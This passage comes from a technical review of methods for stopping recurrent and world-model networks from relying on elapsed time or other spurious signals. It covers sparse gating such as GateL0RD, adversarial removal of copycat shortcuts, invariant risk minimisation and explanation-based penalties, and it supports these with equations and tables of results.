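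The penalty also has to suit the task, and validation data that contain the spurious correlation are a poor guide to the best value of λ. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, set a similar penalty automatically. Their model is a transformer that predicts how objects move, with a penalty on the number of links between objects it uses at each step. They measure the loss of a model with all the links, then remove as many links as they can without exceeding that loss. The resulting models were more robust when irrelevant objects disappeared from the scene.

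Applied to GateL0RD, this method would close as many gates as possible without raising the training error above that of an ordinary network. It would work when elapsed time adds no predictive information beyond the other inputs. When elapsed time does improve predictions on the training data, the ordinary network can use it to lower its loss, and GateL0RD could need to track elapsed time too to match that loss.

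All of these tasks are small simulations. The hidden states had 8 or 16 entries in the prediction tasks and 64 in the grid worlds, and the inputs were a few coordinates or a coarse view of a grid.

### Later networks with sparse updates

Later work has applied sparse updates to larger models that learn from images, but has mainly studied memory and planning. None of the results below comes from a test in which an input stopped tracking elapsed time.

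Jain, Sujit and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating*, modified DreamerV2, a reinforcement learning program that learns to predict its surroundings and practises on its own predictions. DreamerV2 keeps its memory in a GRU, and they made the GRU's update gate random. For each entry in the memory, the network computes a probability p. The entry takes its new value with probability p and otherwise keeps exactly its old one.

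Their penalty measures how far p is from a fixed target κ of 0.3 or 0.4:

p ln(p/κ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − κ))

The penalty is zero when p equals κ and grows as p moves away from κ in either direction. With κ = 0.3, an entry that never changed would add 0.36 at every step, before weighting. If all 1,024 entries stayed at the target, about 307 of them would change at each step, and a given entry would have only a 2.8% chance of staying the same for ten steps. The penalty therefore discourages updating everything at once, but unlike GateL0RD's, it also discourages a state that stays constant. A network that met the target exactly could still track elapsed time.

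Jain and colleagues tested the network in an arena where an agent with a limited view has to find five objects and push them to a goal. With DreamerV2, 14.7% of the objects the agent had seen never reached the goal, compared with 1.4% with the sparse gates. Adding two randomly moving distractors raised these figures to 35.9% and 9.7%. In a larger arena without distractors, the gap was smaller, with 33.7% for DreamerV2 and 25.0% for the sparse gates.

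Jain and colleagues also ran a comparison missing from the robot experiment: they kept the random gates but removed the penalty. Performance was significantly worse in five of nine control tasks, so in this model the penalty contributes something that the gates alone don't. On most of the 12 Atari games tested, the network with sparse gates performed only about as well as DreamerV2. It did worse on *Seaquest* and *Ms. Pacman*, which they describe as games with random elements.

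Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (Goyal et al., 2019) split the hidden state into modules and use attention to choose which ones update. Gumbsch and colleagues point out that the number of active modules is fixed in advance, whereas the L0 penalty lets the number of updates vary. Some modules therefore update at every step, even if nothing hidden has changed, so this kind of sparsity doesn't rule out a clock either.

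Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics*, built GateL0RD into a larger system called THICK. GateL0RD's gates control one part of THICK's hidden state, the context, which changes rarely, for example when a robot grasps a door handle or an agent picks up a key. A second network learns to skip ahead and predict the situation just before the next context change. In dungeon games, agents trained with these longer predictions did at least as well as DreamerV2. Their lead tended to grow with the distance they had to cover, until the task became too hard for both. In robot planning, THICK made no notable difference in a short task with frequent rewards, but it collected more reward when rewards were rare or the task was long.

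THICK shows that GateL0RD's gates can find useful events in images. The 2021 study's three authors all worked on THICK too, so it isn't an independent replication. It would also be a poor test of whether sparse updates prevent reliance on elapsed time. Alongside the context, THICK has an ordinary GRU that changes at every step, and the detailed predictions use both. If an input tracked elapsed time, the GRU could store it even if the context rarely changed.

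### A gate that leaves objects alone

The clearest measurement of what a gate contributes comes from a model without a hidden state. Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), in *Modeling What Changes*, simulated a table with three to eight boxes and trained networks to predict where each box would be after a push. In their sparse model, a gate first decides whether a box will move. If the gate is closed, the model copies the box's position and orientation unchanged. They added the parts of the model one at a time and measured the average error per box:

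| Model | 3 boxes | 5 boxes | 8 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network predicts all boxes | 0.367 | 0.318 | 0.354 |
| The same small network handles each box | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.187 |
| It predicts the change instead of the new position | 0.221 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| A gate decides which boxes change | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.081 |
| Predict that nothing moves | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.081 |

The gate reduced the error by a factor of 1.6 to 2.0, the largest proportional gain of any step. With five boxes, however, handling each box separately helped just as much. Almost all of the gate's benefit came from boxes that didn't move. With three boxes, it cut the error on those from 0.086 to 0.001. For boxes that moved, the sparse model was hardly better than assuming they would stay still.

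Over longer predictions, the gated model did worse than assuming that nothing changes. After twenty steps with five boxes, its error was 0.293, compared with 0.180 for that assumption and 1.097 for the single network. A gate can stop a model from corrupting what should remain constant, but it doesn't make the model better at predicting changes. GateL0RD's sparse updates may help in the same limited way. If so, they would help most on tasks like the robot's, where the hidden fact changes only once.

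Thakkar and colleagues also found that a gate can depend on the training distribution. When they used the sparse model for planning, it failed every time. The planner tested situations where the boxes were nearly at rest, unlike in the training data, and the gate stayed closed when it should have opened. They then changed the gate's inputs from speed to contact and trained it on more varied movements. The success rate rose to 23%, which was not significantly better than the 15% for random actions.

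GateL0RD's gates could fail in the same way, because they also respond to the current input, including the strength of the push. The 97.8% opening rate shows that they mostly did not fail this way in the robot experiment. But if a gate learned to open only after a long run of weak pushes, the network's state would be just as sparse and its predictions would be wrong.

### Sparse values and compressed states

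A sparse hidden state can still change often. In *LpWM*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe each image with a list of numbers, many of them exactly zero, and to predict how the list would change. In a task where a robot pushes a block, these sparse lists raised planning success by 11 to 57 percentage points when the prediction network had medium complexity, but they brought no clear gain with the most powerful networks.

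However, the zeros did not keep the lists stable. In a task with a gripper and a cube, the set of nonzero entries changed mainly when the robot's arm moved, with a correlation of 0.87. Kuang and colleagues then added a penalty that encouraged this set to stay similar from one step to the next. The correlation between its changes and the cube's movement rose from 0.26 to 0.80, while the correlation with the arm's movement fell to 0.40. This resembles how GateL0RD's state follows control of the robot instead of the pushes. But planning was no more successful than before, so a state whose changes are easier to interpret is not necessarily more useful.

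Compression is another way to limit what a network retains. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) fed ten-dimensional signals into a recurrent network of 500 units with fixed random weights. The signals came from systems with only three underlying variables, such as the chaotic Lorenz system, seen from random angles. They trained only the parts of the model after the recurrent network. When the recurrent network's state passed through a narrow layer, the model could predict the next step for new angles and for three systems not in its training data. Without that layer, it learned the training data but could not predict the new angles or the new systems.

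The 500 units changed at every step in both versions, so some kinds of generalisation don't need sparse updates. But Rajpal and Goodman discarded the first 1,000 steps of each run, and by then the network's state had probably lost most traces of when the run began. Their model so had little chance to use elapsed time, and their result can't show that compression would have stopped the model from using it. The robot experiment suggests that a small state is not enough, since the LSTM failed with a hidden state of only eight numbers.

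## Which changes to the data and the training have been tested?

The simplest remedy is to train on data in which the input does not track elapsed time. This worked in the robot simulation, where the GRU and the LSTM were about as accurate as GateL0RD when they trained on full-sized pushes from the start. But it requires new recordings. Researchers have also tried altering existing data and changing the training objective, though mostly on similar problems rather than this one.

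### Randomising the timing

Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023), in *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, trained 30 simple recurrent networks on a memory task. Each network saw two colours, waited seven steps, received a cue that told it which colour mattered, waited again and then reported that colour. The correct answer did not depend on the length of the delay, but that length was the same in every training example. The average error was 16.4° on the colour wheel, but it rose to 87.1° and 81.3° in two tests with delays that had not occurred in training. Random guessing would give an average error of 90°.

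The usual remedy is to vary the delay during training, as Piwek and colleagues did in further networks. *Neural Mechanisms of Working Memory Accuracy Revealed by Recurrent Neural Networks* drew delays between 0 and 3 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds. It cites earlier work in which activity tended to peak at a certain moment when networks had fixed delays and was steadier when delays varied. Bi and Zhou likewise found a weaker time signal with varied delays. Random timing can therefore encourage a stable hidden state without special gates or a penalty.

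When the recordings already exist, you can cut a random number of steps from the start of each one. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) does this to keep a speech decoder from relying on absolute position in time. It also stretches or compresses each trial at random and blanks out blocks of up to 20 steps.

Cutting steps from the start of the robot recordings would weaken the link between push size and elapsed time but not remove it, because the pushes still grow within the part that remains. Removing between 0 and 25 steps and keeping the next 25 would lower the correlation between the size of one component of a push and the step number from 0.65 to √0.15 ≈ 0.39. Cutting would also create a new problem, because if the agent had reached the computer during the missing steps, nothing in the first remaining input would show that it controls the robot.

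*RynnValue* goes further and shuffles the frames. The model estimates how many seconds remain until a robot completes its task. During training it receives eight frames from irregular moments, out of order, so a frame's place in the sequence no longer reveals the answer. The model ranked recordings with an average rank correlation of 0.704, compared with 0.292 for a version trained to predict progress, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shuffling. Shuffling also suits only tasks in which each frame can be judged largely on its own, so it doesn't suit a network that predicts how a robot will move, which needs the steps in order.

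### Mixing, masking and filtering

Another option is to mix recordings from several policies (the rules by which an agent chooses its actions). The pushes could grow in some recordings, shrink in others and show no trend in the rest. How much this helps depends on why the network relies on elapsed time.

If elapsed time helps to predict the answer, mixing reduces the reliance gradually. In the earlier least-squares example, suppose that the clock feature is unrelated to the answer in a share p of the training examples and has the same variance as before. The best weights for the mixture then give these errors on data without the link:

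| Share of training examples without the link | Weight on true signal | Weight on clock | Error without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Even when half the examples lack the link, the model still gives the clock some weight, because the clock is still informative on average.

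A few recordings without a trend may help more when the problem is a gap in the data. The rule that caps each push at the largest size seen at that step has no error on growing pushes. If a share p of the training recordings has full-sized pushes throughout, the capping rule's average error per component becomes p/12, while the correct rule's error stays at zero. The correct rule therefore has the lower error for any share above zero, though with a small share the difference may be too small for training to find it. Gumbsch and colleagues trained on one kind of push or the other, so their results don't show how many recordings without a trend would be enough.

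Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard in *Sonic* to remove the input that tracked elapsed time. Masking works only if the task doesn't need the masked input. The robot networks need the pushes, which determine the movement. Dividing each push by the typical push size at its step would remove the trend, but also the information about how far the agent will move.

As with the EEG recordings, a filter that removes slow signals can remove a slowly drifting voltage but not slow changes in the strength of a fast signal. It also can't fully remove sudden shifts, such as when an electrode slips, because they contain fast components.

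The robot's pushes show how completely a filter can fail. One component of a push is a_t = f_t u_t, where f_t is the growing factor and u_t is random, with mean 0 and variance 1/3. Pushes at different steps are uncorrelated, so the series has no slow component to remove. A simple filter that subtracts the previous value leaves

variance of (a_t − a_{t−1}) = (f_t² + f_{t−1}²)/3,

which still rises from almost 0 to about 0.65 over the recording.

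### Agents that copy their last action

In robot learning, the best-studied failure of this general kind involves recent actions rather than elapsed time. In imitation learning, an agent learns to choose the same action as an expert in each situation. If the expert is a driver who waits at a red light for many steps and then accelerates, a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only once in the recording, but a real car using that policy would never start moving.

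Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They trained agents to imitate experts on six simulated robots, using only joint positions. Seeing two successive positions instead of one lets an agent estimate its speed, but also lets it work out the previous action. The agents' actions were easier to predict from their past actions than the experts' were, and some agents never began to move.

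Wen and colleagues then trained an encoder to discard information about the previous action. The encoder turns the observations into a short code e_t, from which a second network predicts the expert's action a_t. An adversary, a third network, tries to recover the previous action a_{t−1} from the code. The encoder and the action network minimise

error on a_t + λ · (information in e_t) − α · (adversary's error on a_{t−1}),

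while the adversary tries to reduce its own error.

The adversary also receives the next action, a_t. Successive actions are often similar, so an encoder that removed everything about the previous action would also lose much of the information needed to predict a_t. Because the adversary already has a_t, the encoder gains nothing by removing information that the two actions share.

The table compares average rewards, where higher is better:

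| Simulated robot | One frame | Two frames | Recurrent network | Two frames, past randomly dropped | Adversary and information penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | −311 | 830 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 315 | 223 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 367 | 577 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −75 | −80 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 190 | 283 | 1296 | 2428 |
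| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 830 | 406 | 1250 | 1336 |

The recurrent network did worse than the two-frame network on four of the six robots and about the same on the others, so compressing the past into a hidden state did not protect it. Randomly dropping past observations also worked poorly. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) reports that Bansal and colleagues had earlier used this method in driving, hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples. Wen and colleagues suggest that the method suited that case because a single input carried the unwanted information, whereas many inputs carry it in their own tasks.

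The information penalty helped on five of the six robots even without the adversary. The penalty doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted variable, so this result modestly supports the idea behind GateL0RD, that training should penalize a network for what it stores.

On Hopper, the adversary without the information penalty raised the error on held-out expert actions from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but it also raised the reward from 293 to 683. Anyone choosing by held-out error would have rejected the better agent, as with the networks trained on growing pushes.

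Later studies disagree about how common copying still is. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists many earlier reports of agents that did worse with past observations than without them. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found the reverse in diffusion policies, a newer kind of network that generates actions by gradually removing noise. These policies' actions depended less on past actions than the experts' did, and the paper proposes making the network predict past actions as well as future ones. *BPP* (2026) argues that long histories contain irrelevant patterns besides past actions, and gives the policy only a few meaningful past frames.

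Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found long histories less harmful than earlier work had suggested. The harm depended strongly on the network's design and shrank with more data, which suggests ordinary overfitting, since more data of the same kind would not remove a shortcut. When data were scarce, varying the length of the history during training improved on the best fixed-length training by a factor of 1.25 to 2, depending on the task. In one version, the policy received the full history 80% of the time and a shorter one otherwise. These policies see their whole history at once and carry no hidden state forward, so the result may not transfer to an LSTM.

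### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature. It needs training data from several environments, which are sets of data collected under different conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation Φ of the input for which the same final predictor w is the best possible in every environment e:

minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), where w minimises R^e(w∘Φ) in every e

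Here R^e is the average error in environment e. This is hard to solve directly, so in practice they fix w at 1 and minimise

Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R^e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The slope shows whether multiplying all the predictions by the same number would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the predictor is not the best one for that environment, and the penalty is positive.

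In the least-squares example, the penalty can detect a model's reliance on the clock if one environment lacks the link between the clock and the answer. The model trained on data with the link has a slope of zero in the environment where the link holds, because its weights are already the best there. In an environment where the clock is unrelated to the answer, shrinking the model's predictions to about 11% of their size would reduce the error. The slope there is 1.39 and the penalty is 1.93, before multiplying by λ. A model that uses only the true signal, with a weight of 1/2, has a slope of zero in both environments.

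With a single environment, however, ordinary training already leads to a slope of zero, so the penalty changes nothing. A data set with one fixed schedule counts as a single environment, no matter how many recordings it contains. The environments must differ in the spurious link itself. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common practice of shuffling data from different sources together destroys the information about which links are stable.

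IRM can't reject the rule that caps each push if the environments are made by splitting the robot recordings into early and late steps. The rule predicts perfectly in both parts, and a perfect prediction always has a slope of zero. Rejecting the rule would require recordings with strong pushes at early steps, and ordinary training on those recordings would penalise it too. IRM therefore adds most to ordinary training when elapsed time helps to predict the answer and the strength of this link varies.

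The practical version of IRM can also miss a stable rule when suitable environments exist. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analysed a task with two binary features. One agreed with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The other agreed 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in another, but only 10% in the test environment. The test loss was 0.18 for the original form of IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version. Always predicting zero would give 0.50. Kamath and colleagues prove that the failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments.

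The practical version of IRM found the stable rule when the stable feature agreed with the label 75% of the time and the spurious one agreed 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but it can fail even when the spurious feature is the weaker one. Kamath and colleagues also find that IRM is very sensitive to chance variation in finite samples. They cite Rosenfeld and colleagues, who found that a near-optimal solution for the practical version did no better than ordinary training on data far from the training data.

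Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, changed the penalty in two ways. Building on earlier work, they average the absolute size of the slope and then square the result, instead of averaging the squares. They also replace the fixed λ with a small network that learns to make the penalty as large as possible:

minimise over Φ: average error + max over Ψ of λ(Ψ, Φ) · (average |slope|)²

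where Ψ stands for the weights of the small network. In a further version, another network divides the examples into environments using an extra variable, such as a date, and looks for the division that makes the penalty largest.

Wang and colleagues tested the new method on predicting house prices, training on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and testing on houses from the following fifty years. With ten-year environments, the average squared error was 0.459 for the practical version of IRM and 0.338 for the new method. When the methods had to infer the environments from the year of construction, an earlier method had an error of 0.320 and the new one 0.262. In a simulation whose data shifted over time, the new method raised accuracy from 86.7% to 89.4% with known environments. These tests compared it with other methods for distribution shifts, not with ordinary training, and the networks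 were not recurrent.

A date can help in this way only if the spurious link changes between dates. Grouping the robot recordings by step number would separate weaker pushes from stronger ones, but every recording follows the same schedule, so the time-dependent rule would still fit every group.

### Tests on sequences

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) tested IRM and seven other methods on ten sequence datasets. Three of the datasets were artificial and contained a spurious feature that predicted the label better than the true one in training. Its relationship to the label then reversed.

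In Spurious-Fourier, each signal combines a slow and a fast wave. The fast wave agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The slow wave agrees 80% or 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. In Temporal Coloured MNIST, a network receives four coloured handwritten digits in a row and must predict whether the sum of the current and previous digit is odd or even. The digits agree with the label 75% of the time, and the colours agree 80%, 90% or 10% of the time.

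One version of the digit task varies the link between colour and label from video to video. The other varies it within each video, so that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time at the first prediction, 80% at the second and 10% at the third. The second version is closer to the elapsed-time case because the reliability of colour depends on the position in the sequence.

When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues chose the settings by error on held-out data from the training environments, every method scored between 9.2% and 10.4% on all three tasks. That is the accuracy of a network that follows the spurious feature completely. They then chose the settings by accuracy on the test environment:

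| Method | Spurious-Fourier | Digits, link varies between videos | Digits, link varies within videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.1% | 30.3% | 28.6% |
| IRM | 58.8% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| VREx | 63.7% | 49.7% | 50.6% |
| Best of the six other methods | 21.5% | 33.5% | 33.7% |

VREx penalises differences in error between environments. Both it and IRM clearly beat ordinary training, but guessing would score 50%. On the digits, both methods seem to have stopped relying on colour without learning much about the sums. A network that ignores its input also has a stable rule, and selecting networks by test accuracy would favour it over one that follows the colours. Only the Spurious-Fourier results are good evidence that the methods learned some of the true rule, and their accuracy there was still well below 75%.

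The gains disappeared on real data. Across five classification tasks, including sleep stages from EEG and sign language from video, ordinary training averaged 66.4% accuracy when the researchers chose settings without using the test environment. IRM averaged 62.6% and VREx 59.6%. The best method, which adds an information penalty to ordinary training, reached 67.6%. The data sets differ in their people, devices or laboratories, so these results don't measure reliance on elapsed time, but they show that IRM can reduce accuracy when the shift is less extreme than in the artificial tasks.

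### Marking what the model should ignore

If a person can recognise the misleading part of a recording, training can penalise the model for using it. Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, first calculate how much the model's output depends on the input at each time step. They call this the explanation e(x). A person then marks the irrelevant steps with a mask a(x), which is 1 at those steps and 0 elsewhere. The training loss for D examples is

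task error + λ · (1/D) Σ_x Σ_t (e_t(x) · a_t(x))².

The model can still receive the marked values, but training penalises it for responding to them. A second version, for when the misleading pattern runs through the whole recording, applies a Fourier transform to the explanation and penalises marked frequencies.

The test on real data used sensor recordings from a metal press. The model had to detect faulty production, but the speed of the press also changed the shape of the sensor curve, and in the training data speed was linked to faulty production. An expert marked the regions of the curve that varied with speed. Without the marks, a convolutional network was right 66% of the time on data where speed and faults were not linked. Marking two regions raised this to 78%, and marking four raised it to 82%. The same network reached 95% when it trained on data without the link, so the penalty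 recovered only about half of the lost accuracy.

Kraus and colleagues also added artificial patterns to standard data sets. On one set of machine recordings, the correction raised accuracy from 74% to 93%, compared with 99% when the pattern was never added. Marking 5% of the examples was enough for a large improvement. But a network given two misleading patterns could switch from one to the other. On sleep recordings with one pattern at certain time steps and another at certain frequencies, accuracy was 10% without correction, 24% with only the time steps marked, 4% with only the frequencies marked and 48% with both marked.

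None of the models was recurrent. The method would also be hard to use on the robot recordings, because every push affects the movement and a person could not mark any step as irrelevant. The growing pushes have no particular frequency either. The method would also miss a clock that the network builds in its hidden state from its own biases, because the explanation covers only the inputs.

### What each remedy needs

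The remedies differ most in what someone must know or have before training:

| Remedy | What it needs | Usable with only the growing-push recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| Random timing, or mixing policies | Control over data collection, or some data without the link | No |
| Masking | The misleading input, which the task must not need | No, the pushes determine the movement |
| Filtering | A frequency range that contains the link and little else | No, the trend has no such range |
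| Adversary | The value of the unwanted variable at each step | Yes, with the step number, but untested |
| IRM | Environments in which the link differs | No, all follow one schedule |
| IRM with inferred environments | A variable along which the link changes | No, for the same reason |
| *Right on Time* | Marks on irrelevant steps or frequencies | No, every push matters |
| GateL0RD | A task whose hidden facts change rarely | Yes, and tested |

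The adversary is worth testing on the robot recordings because the variable to be removed, the step number, is already known. The adversary would receive the correct movement and try to recover the step number from the hidden state. The network could then keep information about time that the movement reveals, such as the size of the current push, but would have to discard a more precise count. However, when the pushes grow over a recording, the network could still respond wrongly to a strong push near the start, where it had never seen one.

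GateL0RD requires an assumption about the task instead of knowledge about the link, so it could improve generalisation with only one schedule in the training data. This is an advantage when nobody has noticed the link. But the assumption was wrong for the more varied recordings of the robot arm, and sparse updates would probably have helped little with the EEG recordings.

Several of these methods also require choosing the strength of a penalty, and the results near 10% in *WOODS* show that ordinary validation can lead to a very poor choice. Even a small set of recordings without the link would therefore be valuable for setting this strength. Those recordings could be used for training instead, but they would then no longer be an independent test of whether the remedy worked.
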